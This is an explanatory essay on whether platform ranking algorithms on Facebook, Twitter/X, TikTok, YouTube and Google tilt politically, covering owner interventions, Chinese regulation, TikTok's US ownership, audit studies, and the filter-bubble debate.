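In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would test showing less political content, which then made up about 6% of what people saw. The test began with small groups of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, followed by the United States. That August Facebook said it would rely less on predictions of comments and shares when ranking political posts. According to internal documents described in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Wanted Out of Politics* (Horwitz, Hagey and Glazer, 2023), politics eventually fell below 3% of views. The documents also showed that views of publishers Facebook rated as high quality fell by more than views of outlets that users trusted less.

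In February 2024, Instagram and Threads, Meta's other social networks, went further and stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow, unless the user changed a setting. Meta's definition of political content included laws, elections and "social topics". None of this favoured a party on its face, and no document released so far suggests that it was meant to. It did favour people who already had large followings, because new candidates and campaign groups depend on recommendations to reach an audience.

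Meta reversed the policy on 7 January 2025, 13 days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. It said it would phase political content back in and rank it by much the same signals as other posts. It also announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. Zuckerberg said that users wanted more politics again and called the election a cultural tipping point. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats against Zuckerberg, he answered "probably", but this was an opinion about Meta's motive from someone with an interest in the answer. The announced changes applied equally to both parties' posts, but the timing makes it hard to believe that politics played no part.

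Meta still blocks some political material. Axios' *How TikTok became a flashpoint in the ICE firestorm* (January 2026) cited a Wired report that Meta had started blocking links to ICE List, a website that publishes the names of people it claims work for the Department of Homeland Security.

### Complaints about Twitter under its earlier owners

For years before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Republicans accused it of suppressing them. Much of the argument was about shadow banning, which usually means reducing an account's visibility without telling its owner. In July 2018 Vice News reported that several prominent Republicans, including the party's chairwoman, no longer appeared in Twitter's search suggestions when people typed their names. Twitter confirmed the fault and said its software had been using the behaviour of an account's followers as a signal of quality. It removed that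 signal from search suggestions. Jack Dorsey, then the chief executive, told Congress that the problem had affected some 600,000 accounts across the political spectrum.

Twitter restricted the laptop story more than Facebook did. It blocked links to the story, even in private messages, under a rule against hacked material, and locked the *New York Post* out of its account for about two weeks. It stopped blocking the links within two days, and Dorsey said the block had been wrong.

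After buying Twitter, Musk gave a few chosen writers access to internal messages and records, which they published from December 2022 as the "Twitter Files". Matt Taibbi's instalment on the Hunter Biden laptop story showed employees arguing over whether the rule on hacked material applied. Taibbi wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the decision to block the story. He also reported that Twitter had acted on removal requests from both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign in 2020, but argued that the system favoured Democrats because most of the staff did.

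Bari Weiss's instalment bears more directly on ranking. Screenshots of an internal tool showed "Do Not Amplify" on the account of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, "Search Blacklist" on that of the broadcaster Dan Bongino, and "Trends Blacklist" on that of Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns. Twitter had not told the account holders that they were on these lists, which are the cruder way to tilt a feed described in the previous section. In 2018 the company had said "we do not shadow ban", which was accurate under its own definition of the term, hiding posts from everyone except their author, but misled anyone who used the ordinary definition.

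The files did not include a full list of the accounts with such labels or a count by party. A handful of conservative examples cannot show whether Twitter restricted conservatives more often than comparable accounts on the left, or why. Musk's company released only excerpts from the records that could have settled this.

*Silenced on Social Media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) repeatedly tested a random sample of roughly 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadow bans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 Twitter accounts that were politically active in October 2020. Twitter later suspended those that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag 4.4 times as often as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump group had also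 linked to far more low-quality news sites, even when a politically balanced panel of ordinary people judged the quality, so a politically neutral rule against misinformation would also have led to more suspensions in that group. The study cannot rule out that Twitter's staff were also biased, and it examined suspensions, not ranking.

### Musk's own posts

The clearest report of a boost to a named account concerns Elon Musk, Twitter's owner. During the Super Bowl on 12 February 2023, President Biden's post supporting one of the teams got about 29 million views, while Musk's got about 9 million. In *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first*, published in the newsletter Platformer, Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported that Musk's cousin asked the company's engineers for help in the middle of the night. About 80 people worked on Musk's lower view count. By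 the next afternoon, according to Platformer's sources, they had exempted his posts from the usual filters and multiplied the posts' ranking scores by 1,000.

Many users did find their feeds full of Musk's posts that day, and Musk joked about it. He later called the report false, saying that his views and likes relative to his follower count showed no unusual boost and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as original posts. A bug might explain the flood of replies, but not the detailed account of the engineers' night, which rests on people inside the company. The reported change had a personal aim and gave more reach to a man with strong political opinions, but nobody has reported that the engineers changed the scores of a party or a viewpoint.

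Seven weeks later Twitter published part of its ranking code, and readers soon found labels in it for Musk, Democrats, Republicans and "power users". In a live audio discussion that day, an engineer said the company used the labels only for statistics, to check that a change to the ranking did not affect one group more than another. Musk said he had not known about them and that they should not be there. Twitter deleted them within hours.

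The code partly supports the engineer's account, because it used the labels to count posts, not to score them. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI interprets it as showing a preference for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans. The labels alone do not establish either claim, since counts by party can help a platform keep a ranking change even-handed or choose one that tilts the feed. The label for Musk is harder to explain as a fairness check, because engineers who can see how each experiment affects their employer's reach have an obvious reason to drop the ones that reduce it.

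### The jump in July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed Trump soon afterwards. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, studied the reach of Musk's posts in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias* (2024). They collected views, reposts and likes for Musk and a group of other prominent accounts from January to October, then searched for a date when the usual level changed abruptly and found one in mid-July. From then on Musk's posts got 138% more views and 238% more reposts than before.

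The other accounts' numbers also rose, so the researchers asked how much more Musk's had risen. As an invented example, suppose the comparison accounts went from 1 million views per post to 1.5 million, while Musk went from 10 million to 24 million. If Musk's views had grown at the same rate as the others', they would have reached 15 million per post. The other 9 million need an explanation specific to Musk.

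A new multiplier on Musk's account would be such an explanation, but so would the news. Musk had just become the most famous backer of a candidate who had survived a shooting. The Republican convention opened two days later, and Biden left the race on 21 July. Readers had good reasons to seek out Musk's posts and repost them. X's ranking model learns from reactions, so it would also have raised his scores without a new multiplier. The comparison removes whatever affected all the accounts equally, but it cannot separate a change in the code from a change in public interest in Musk when both would have started in the same week.

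Graham and Andrejevic also compared Republican-leaning with Democratic-leaning accounts. After the break, the Republican accounts gained more views than the Democratic ones, but not more likes or reposts. This points a little more towards a change in recommendations, since a surge of enthusiasm should have raised likes along with views. But curious or hostile readers also look at posts without liking them, and the researchers wrote only of a possible bias. X's records of who saw which post, and why, could show whether recommendations changed, but X has not released them. Experiments that compare feeds for the same users give better evidence on whether X's ranking favours the right in general.

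### Slower links

A platform can also discourage people from reading a source after they click a link to it. Links on X pass through the company's own address, t.co, before they reach the outside site. In August 2023, Merrill and Harwell timed these links for the *Washington Post* article *Elon Musk's X is throttling traffic to websites he dislikes* and found a delay of about five seconds for some sites, including the *New York Times*, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack. Most other links opened almost at once. X began removing the delays within hours of the newspaper's questions and gave no explanation.

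Anyone could repeat this test with a stopwatch, so the evidence that X delayed the links is much better than the evidence for most changes to ranking. X's motive is less clear. Musk had publicly attacked the *New York Times*, but most of the other sites were competitors. The following month, the news site The Markup found that X was still slowing links to several rival networks, which suggests commercial reasons at least as much as political ones. Either way, a newspaper would lose readers, because people often give up on a page that takes five seconds to load.

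### China's rules for recommendation algorithms

In China the government openly tells platforms which political slant to take. In April 2018, regulators shut down a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for products that did not match "core socialist values" and promised to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

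Regulations that took effect on 1 March 2022 turned such expectations into general rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. Article 6 requires companies that recommend content by algorithm to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting material that fits the Communist Party's line. Article 11 requires them to show approved material in the most visible places, such as the first screen of the home page, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows, and to have a way for staff to intervene by hand. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the regulator.

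The same regulations include protections that many Western users lack, such as a right to switch off personalised recommendations, but their political aim is explicit in the published law. It is not clear from the law how each company carries out that aim, for example whether it adds a bonus to the ranking scores of approved posts or reserves places for them.

The rules cover services offered in mainland China, so they apply to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, but not to TikTok, which does not operate there. American politicians worried that Beijing would make ByteDance do something similar abroad. They had one documented precedent in TikTok's leaked moderation guidelines, which the *Guardian* published in 2019. The guidelines required staff to remove or restrict videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. ByteDance said it had already retired them.

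### Who controls TikTok in the United States

Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. After long delays, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. According to its founding statement, it has three lead investors with 15% each: the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, which makes it the largest single shareholder, according to an internal memo cited in Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the seven-member board.

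The joint venture retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. It also sets the moderation rules. Advertising, marketing and e-commerce stay with TikTok's global business. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* relayed a report that some American employees would move to a separate company owned by ByteDance. ByteDance still owns the algorithm. Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026) explains that the joint venture is to license a copy.

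Control of the feed is therefore divided. Formally, the joint venture can change what Americans see by retraining the algorithm or moderating content. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is a close ally of Trump, so many users who had never worried about Chinese government influence over the feed began to worry about influence from the White House.

### The accusations of January 2026

Within days, users complained that TikTok was holding back videos about immigration raids and about Alex Pretti and Renee Good, two people shot dead in Minneapolis that month. Some could not send the name "Epstein" in private messages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opened a review of the company's moderation. The Standard's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing content critical of Trump* reported that his office claimed to have confirmed cases of suppression but gave no details. Chris Murphy,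 a Democratic senator, put the alleged censorship at the top of a list of threats to democracy.

TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre and denied changing its moderation rules. Oracle confirmed that one of its centres had lost power in that weekend's winter storm. A TikTok spokesman told NPR that no rule prohibited the name "Epstein" in messages and that the company was investigating why some had been blocked (*TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages*, 2026). NPR's own tests found that the block affected some users and not others, which fits a fault better than a policy but does not prove that a fault was the cause.

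In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics checked the public part of the story by tracking more than 100,000 videos with political keywords such as "ICE", "Alex Pretti" and "Trump", and others with words such as "recipe" and "Oscar". If TikTok had suppressed politics, political videos should have fallen while the others did not. New posts on every topic dropped almost to zero on 25 January, the morning of the reported power cut. Posts about the shootings and the raids recovered about 24 hours later. Total views fell and rebounded in the same way for political and non-political topics.

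This is good evidence against broad suppression of those topics that week. It does not rule out the removal of a small number of posts, or a swap in which the platform hid anti-Trump videos and promoted pro-Trump ones with the same keywords. The academics also had no access to private messages or individual users' feeds. They warned against careless accusations, because a company that expects people to accuse it of currying favour whatever it does has less reason to avoid doing so.

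Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, later looked for a difference in reach between the two sides on Trump, immigration enforcement, and Israel and Palestine. They recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026, and divided each count by the account's number of followers. When they pooled all 556,946 hourly readings, one side seemed to get much less reach, with odds of more than 10^140 to one against chance.

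The researchers show that this figure is worthless because it treats 99 readings of one video as independent evidence. When they gave each account a single value, the gap disappeared. The side that had seemed suppressed had larger accounts, and on Israel and Palestine it posted mostly in Arabic. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more reactions per view than videos from the opposing sides.

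The result rules out a moderate or large penalty for one side among these accounts, but not a small one. There were too few videos about immigration enforcement to support a conclusion on that topic. The result also would not reveal a cut that affected both sides equally. Because the study has no data from before the takeover, it cannot show whether anything changed in January.

Individual cases continue to appear. In Talking Points Memo's *TikTok Doesn’t Want Us To Talk About the News* (2026), the journalist Hunter Walker reported that TikTok removed his video about Benito Mussolini's footballer great-grandson almost at once and rejected his appeal, then restored the video after he wrote to the press office. YouTube had accepted the same clip. Automated moderation that cannot distinguish reporting on fascists from praise for them would explain the removal just as well as a political instruction.

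### What ByteDance still does

A TikTok spokeswoman told NPR in February that the company had not changed the algorithm since the new investors arrived. Benjamin Guinaudeau, who led the data analysis for Good Authority, replied in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) that nobody outside the company could verify such a statement. Outsiders would notice if all political content suddenly disappeared, but subtle changes would be nearly impossible to detect with the data TikTok provides.

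The same difficulty applies to ByteDance's influence. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, argued in a letter to the joint venture that the licence preserves the working relationship Congress had wanted to end. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over a one-time copy of the code or would keep monitoring it and supplying updates, and which company would design and train the models.

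The joint venture's main safeguards are a review of the source code and the retraining, and Markey doubted both. TikTok's software has an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official told a court in 2024 that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. Reviewers would also have to distinguish commercial adjustments from political ones. If ByteDance issued an urgent security update, they would have to choose between checking it properly and protecting users quickly. The company had not disclosed which models the retraining covered or when it would happen. If it covers only part of the system, ByteDance's earlier choices could survive in the rest.

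Beijing also has some leverage over ByteDance. According to the Congressional Research Service, a firm backed by China's internet regulator owns 1% of the Chinese company that holds TikTok's core technology, and the stake comes with a board seat. China has also restricted the export of social media algorithms since August 2020, which may be one reason ByteDance licensed TikTok's instead of selling it.

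## Do ranking algorithms favour one political side?

Most audits of Twitter and X have found that the ranking helps right-leaning content more than left-leaning content. An algorithm audit is a test, run from inside or outside a company, that measures what a system shows to whom. Its result depends heavily on what the auditors compare the feed with. There is less evidence about other platforms, and critics of search engines and news apps complain that these favour the left.

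### What amplification measures

Auditors usually compare how common a type of post is in two feeds:

amplification = (share of algorithmic feed ÷ share of chronological feed − 1) × 100%

Suppose right-leaning posts make up 10% of a user's chronological feed and 15% of the algorithmic one, while left-leaning posts rise from 20% to 24%. Amplification is 15 ÷ 10 − 1 = 50% for the right and 24 ÷ 20 − 1 = 20% for the left. The ranking amplifies the right more, but the user still sees more posts from the left, so the feed leans left when measured against an even split.

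### Twitter's experiment on its own users

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one. Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of cause, because any steady difference between the two groups' feeds must come from the ranking. Outsiders can also recruit users and assign each of them a feed at random, but only the platform can run such an experiment on millions of people over several years.

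Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group of nearly two million daily users to study tweets by politicians in seven countries. They tracked 3,634 elected politicians and compared the chronological group with 4% of all other accounts, according to Silicon Republic's *Twitter algorithm amplifies right-wing voices, study finds*. They measured amplification by the number of people reached, so 100% meant that a party's tweets reached twice as large a share of users with the ranking as without it. A tweet counted as seen once half of it had been on screen for half a second, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

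The ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in every country studied except Germany. In Canada it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%, and in Britain it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. In the United States, where the researchers also examined 6.2 million political news articles, the ranking favoured right-leaning news sources.

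The gap appeared between parties as groups but not between individual politicians. This can happen because a party's figure counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. If the ranking shows one party's politicians to the same extra users, but shows each of another party's politicians to different extra users, the second party gains more as a group even when each politician gains equally.

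Several of the researchers worked for Twitter, and a company can choose which of its experiments to publish. But the result contradicted what Republicans were saying about Twitter at the time, and the company had no obvious reason to invent it. A subtler weakness is that ranking had also influenced what the chronological group saw, because politicians had had four years to learn what the algorithm rewarded, and both groups saw the tweets they wrote as a result. The researchers did not establish why the right gained more. Their results also describe an earlier version of Twitter, which has since changed its owner and its ranking model.

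### Volunteers who share their feeds

Researchers without a platform's help can ask people to install a browser extension that copies their feeds. The users and their histories are real, but volunteers are not a random sample, and each study usually covers only a few days.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the top ten tweets from each feed and asked the users about each tweet. Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan by 0.24 standard deviations (s.d., a measure of how widely answers normally vary) and more hostile to the other side by the same amount. Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed far more anger, by 0.75 s.d., and users wanted them less than the chronological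 ones, by 0.18 s.d.

"Partisan" here means distance from the centre, so a far-left tweet and a far-right one scored the same. The study is therefore evidence that ranking favoured divisive tweets, but it does not show which side gained. Its volunteers were also more likely to be Democrats (56%) than American Twitter users in a large election survey (43%).

The appendix to the 2023 preprint of the study points to a problem with the chronological baseline. News outlets lost the most from ranking, probably because they post so often. If a newspaper posts 50 times a day and an activist twice, a chronological feed gives the newspaper 25 times as much space, and almost any ranking by interest will narrow that gap. If one side's supporters follow more newspapers than the other's, this effect could look like a political tilt in an audit.

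Splitting volunteers by their politics quickly leaves small groups. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) had 51 far-left participants. They estimated that the ranking amplified tweets from these participants' far-left friends by 21.8%, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 5% to 43%.

The study behind the Stanford HAI article on outrage used a larger group. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for party, gender and ethnicity. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal achievement. The researchers then used an LLM to label which of those values each post expressed, and tested which posts by followed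 accounts X was more likely to promote into "For You".

For each person, the researchers correlated how the 19 values ranked in the questionnaire with how the same values ranked in their feed. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X's ranking promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Same test in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |

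The posts available from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The mismatch therefore arose when X chose among those posts. It promoted posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted those about caring for others and protecting nature.

These values are distinct from party positions, so a post that praises the police for catching a burglar expresses security whichever party its writer supports. Democrats got a feed further from what they say they care about. It is reasonable to suspect that this feed leaned further right, but Epstein and colleagues did not measure that directly.

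### Accounts that researchers run themselves

Sock puppets are accounts that researchers create to record what a platform shows to a given kind of user. The researchers control everything the accounts do, so they can make two accounts differ in only one respect. Critics usually object that scripted accounts behave nothing like people, and that a feed that adapts to behaviour may treat them differently from real users.

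Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 such accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*. A quarter of the accounts followed left-leaning outlets and leading Democrats, a quarter followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, and a quarter followed a balanced mix. The rest followed nobody, like a new user. None of the accounts liked, replied to or clicked on anything.

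Ye and colleagues wanted to study posts from accounts that a user does not follow. A chronological feed never shows these posts, so they needed other baselines, and the results depended heavily on which one they used. Accounts that followed nobody saw far more from the right than from the left. Among the 20 authors X showed them most, right-leaning authors had 30.2% of the exposure (weighted by position in the feed) and left-leaning authors had 12.9%. Among the top 100 authors, the gap narrowed to 31.4% against 20.8%. But accounts with a balanced set of follows got a roughly even mix of recommendations. When the researchers used those balanced accounts as the baseline, the authors that X amplified for left-leaning accounts got a slightly larger lift (37%) than the authors it amplified for right-leaning accounts (30%).

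X's default feed leaned right for newcomers in those weeks, and following a few balanced sources removed most of the lean. But an even split may be the wrong standard for a newcomer's feed if more of the popular political posts on X at the time came from the right. Other audits have found smaller differences. The literature review in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a study of Twitter that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors.

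For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues set up fake accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia and trained each one by having it watch one party's videos. They then recorded what the app recommended between April and November 2024, over 323 runs and about 394,000 videos. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.8% more recommendations from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. Much of the difference came from videos attacking the other party.

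That comparison doesn't need a chronological feed as a baseline, because it compares the two groups with each other. It assumes that the training was equally strong for both. If the Republican training videos were more distinctive, TikTok could have identified those accounts' politics sooner. The later study of TikTok by Ibrahim and Girmay, described above, found no clear gap in April 2026, but it measured views per follower, and TikTok had a new owner by then, so the two results do not contradict each other.

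*From institutional journalism to political extremes* examined YouTube's recommendations in France, where more than two parties compete. Automated browsers with no viewing history opened the site's French news section more than 12,000 times between 17 January and 10 April 2022, the day of the presidential election's first round. On each visit, the browser picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next four, while the researchers recorded the suggestions shown alongside. They counted 444,116 recommendations of videos by far-left political figures and 150,927 of videos by far-right figures, compared with 643 for centrists, 480 for the moderate left and 292 for the moderate right.

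Voters were much more evenly divided. Emmanuel Macron, the centrist president, came first with about 28% of the vote, ahead of Marine Le Pen on the far right with 23% and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the researchers class as far left, with 22%. But the vote is only one possible baseline, and the researchers did not measure how many videos each camp had uploaded. Mélenchon had spent years building a large YouTube channel. The researchers also gave political labels only to people's own channels, so an interview with Macron on a television station's channel counted as television.

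The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 444,116 far-left recommendations, but the sample sizes for its statistical models imply only about 88,000, along with 15,000 far-right ones, and only about 303,000 even for all channels native to YouTube combined. On either count the moderates had about 1% or less, so the main finding probably holds, but the exact ratio between far left and far right is unreliable.

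### Sock puppets with an LLM in charge

An LLM can make sock puppets behave more like people. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US election, to 28 November. They used census and survey data to write 14 personas, such as a conservative pensioner or a young progressive, and gave each persona 80 accounts. OpenAI's GPT-4o read every post in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account visited both the algorithmic and the chronological feed every day, and together the accounts saw more than 200,000 posts.

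For each type of post, the table shows the share of the chronological feed and the amplification. Multiplying the two gives the approximate share of the algorithmic feed.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Amplification | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | 6.1% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | 18.5% |
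| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 5.4% |

The rise in right-leaning posts is too large to be chance, though the fall in left-leaning posts could be. Part of the rise comes from X showing more political posts overall. Among political posts, the right-leaning share rose from about 39% to 42%, and the left-leaning share fell from 17% to 14%.

Most of the imbalance was already in the chronological feed, which had 2.3 right-leaning posts for every left-leaning one. The ranking raised this to 3. But X had also influenced the chronological feed, because GPT-4o had chosen which accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions.

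X amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for left-leaning personas (22.3%) and right-leaning ones (24.5%). It reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning personas but barely changed them for left-leaning ones. It increased toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning personas, with no detectable increase for the others.

Morosini and colleagues also changed an account's apparent age, gender or location while keeping its behaviour the same. Averaged over all personas, this had no reliable effect. For particular personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, against about 13 expected by chance, so the effect of these details on X may vary between kinds of user.

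GPT-4o used the accounts in place of real people, and the researchers pushed it to act on at least one post in five. If it liked too many posts of one kind, the feed would have adapted. All the accounts were new, and the three weeks after Trump's victory were not a typical period. Still, the direction of the result agrees with audits that used different methods, including an experiment with real users by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), which also found that X's ranking amplified conservative content.

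### Do search engines and news apps lean left?

Frank Filingeri, in RealClearPolitics' *The Algorithmic Tilt* (2026), argues that internet information systems have a "structural tilt toward left-wing views" because of how companies build them. The usual evidence is a count of sources. AllSides reported in 2023 that 63% of the articles it sampled on Google News came from outlets it rates as left-leaning and 6% from outlets on the right. *Search as News Curator* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2019) found a similar split in Google Search's "Top Stories" box, where left-leaning sources made up 62% of appearances and right-leaning ones 11%. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, examined 620 stories that Apple News featured in January 2026 and said none came from a right-leaning outlet.

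These gaps are too wide to be accidents of sampling, and a shortage of right-leaning outlets cannot easily explain them. The 182 American news sources in *News source bias and sentiment on social media* had an average rating of −1.75 on a scale from −42 (extreme left) to +42 (extreme right), so a service that gave every outlet an equal chance of appearing would look nearly balanced.

The *New York Times* and CNN publish much more original reporting than most right-leaning sites, so a search engine that rewards fresh, widely cited reporting will show them more often, whatever their politics. *The Economist* tested Google for political bias in *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* (2019). Its journalists collected 175,000 links from Google's news results for 31 search terms and predicted each site's share of the links from features such as its output and reputation. If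 Google favoured the left, left-wing sites should have appeared more often than predicted, but they did not.

Conservatives can object that a source's reputation is a political judgement, since journalists and fact-checkers do much of the rating. If those raters lean left, adjusting for their ratings will hide a real tilt. Ratings by politically balanced panels of ordinary readers would at least partly answer this objection. The study of Twitter suspensions in the previous section used such a panel, and the quality gap between the two sides' sources remained.

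Ranking can also favour the right when the mix of sources leans left. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, collected results from the browsers of 187 people around Trump's first inauguration. Results near the top of the page leaned further right than those near the bottom, so Google's ordering slightly favoured the right. At Apple News, human editors pick the top stories, so if those stories lean left, the cause is mainly the editors' choices, which an audit of the ranking algorithm would miss.

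Search suggestions could also be politically slanted, but the one careful test here found little slant. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) collected 21,407 of Google's suggestions for searches on 55 German politicians. Only politicians from the CSU, Bavaria's conservative party, stood out, with slightly fewer suggestions about politics. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it may well be due to chance because the study tested several parties and topics.

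### Why would a ranking favour the right?

An owner could have ordered a political tilt. The appendix to the 2023 preprint by Milli's team has some evidence that Musk's account received special treatment. In its data, which cover 11 to 27 February 2023, his account was by far the most amplified. Platformer reported during those weeks that engineers had multiplied the scores of his posts. The data make that report more credible than Musk's denial, but a boost for his account doesn't show that Republicans were boosted too.

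The owner's intent is a poor general explanation for a rightward slant. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured the right in 2020, when Jack Dorsey ran the company and conservatives were accusing it of suppressing them. TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican under a Chinese owner. In 2024, X boosted right-leaning posts nearly equally in the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. A fixed bonus for the right would produce this pattern, but so could a model that had learned from reactions across the whole platform.

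Another possibility is that the ranking favours provocative posts, and that one side's posts are more provocative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, and that X then shows them more such posts because it gives predicted replies heavy weight. The posts that Democrats liked (0.25) and reposted (0.41) matched their values well, while those they replied to did not (−0.07). The figure for Republicans' replies was slightly positive (0.06).

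The loop is plausible, but the data behind it are limited. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, which would be about 65, were replies. The sock puppet results are a bigger problem for this explanation, because GPT-4o's accounts could not reply and the accounts of Ye and colleagues did nothing, yet both groups saw a tilt to the right. A user's own angry replies therefore cannot be the whole cause. The ranking model could still have learned from millions of other people's replies that such posts get a reaction, and then shown them to everyone.

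The two sides may also post different things, or different amounts. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that negative articles from right-leaning papers got 122% more Facebook shares than comparable articles, while those from left-leaning papers got 70% more. Ranking by engagement would turn that difference into extra reach for the right. But the study found no such difference on Twitter, where most of the audits took place.

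The number of posts each side publishes affects some audits more than others. If the accounts a user follows on one side post twice as much, they fill twice as much of both feeds, so the amplification ratio stays the same. But "For You" also draws on posts from the whole platform, so a surplus of right-leaning posts by strangers can raise the ratio. This could explain part of what Morosini and colleagues found. It cannot directly explain the gap in Epstein and colleagues' study, which covered only posts by accounts that people already followed. On TikTok, the Republican advantage remained after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for each video's likes, views, shares and comments and each channel's followers. This suggests that popularity is not the full explanation, but TikTok ranks videos using predictions, such as expected viewing time, that outsiders cannot see.

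Provocation and differences in what people post probably explain more of the general pattern than an owner's orders do. The explanations can overlap, because an owner who learns that an engagement formula helps one side can decide to keep it. A change at X may help separate them. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in response to the study by Epstein and colleagues that the company had since greatly reduced the promotion of polarising posts. According to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), Bier said that the prediction of replies had done much to push such posts up, and that a change in July 2026 gave more weight to friends' posts. If replies caused the tilt, an audit using the 2024 methods on the new feed should find a much smaller one. A tilt of the same size would suggest that the cause was what people post, other signals in the model, or a deliberate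 bonus.

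## Does personalisation shut people inside filter bubbles?

The filter bubble claim is that personalisation separates users from one another, so a feed that leans right for everybody does not create filter bubbles. Most studies find that personalised ranking slightly narrows the political information people see, and that their own choices of friends, sources and search terms narrow it more. But much of this research is old and American, and it covers Google and Facebook better than TikTok.

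### What Sunstein and Pariser claimed

The idea is older than social media. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, described a "Daily Me", a digital newspaper tailored to a single reader. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Republic.com* (2001) that such newspapers would be bad for democracy, because readers who picked only the topics and opinions they liked would lose chance encounters with other views and have less in common with their fellow citizens. He also argued that groups that heard only their own side would become more extreme. Sunstein was mainly describing filtering that readers do for themselves.

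Eli Pariser, an internet activist, argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software at Google and Facebook now guessed what each user wanted and created "a unique universe of information for each of us" (quoted in *Through the Newsfeed Glass*). He said users had not chosen this universe and could not see what it left out. Pariser had noticed conservative friends disappearing from his own Facebook feed, and he thought this was because he clicked more often on liberal friends' links.

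The book's opening example fits the claim less well. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got links about the spill on the first page, and the other got investment information. But both friends were educated, left-leaning white women from the American Northeast, so their politics cannot explain the difference.

Pariser's claim combines three statements, and each could be true without the others:

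- People who make the same request get different results.
- The differences follow people's politics, so each side gets more of what it already believes.
- The algorithm causes the narrowing, and the person's own choices do not.

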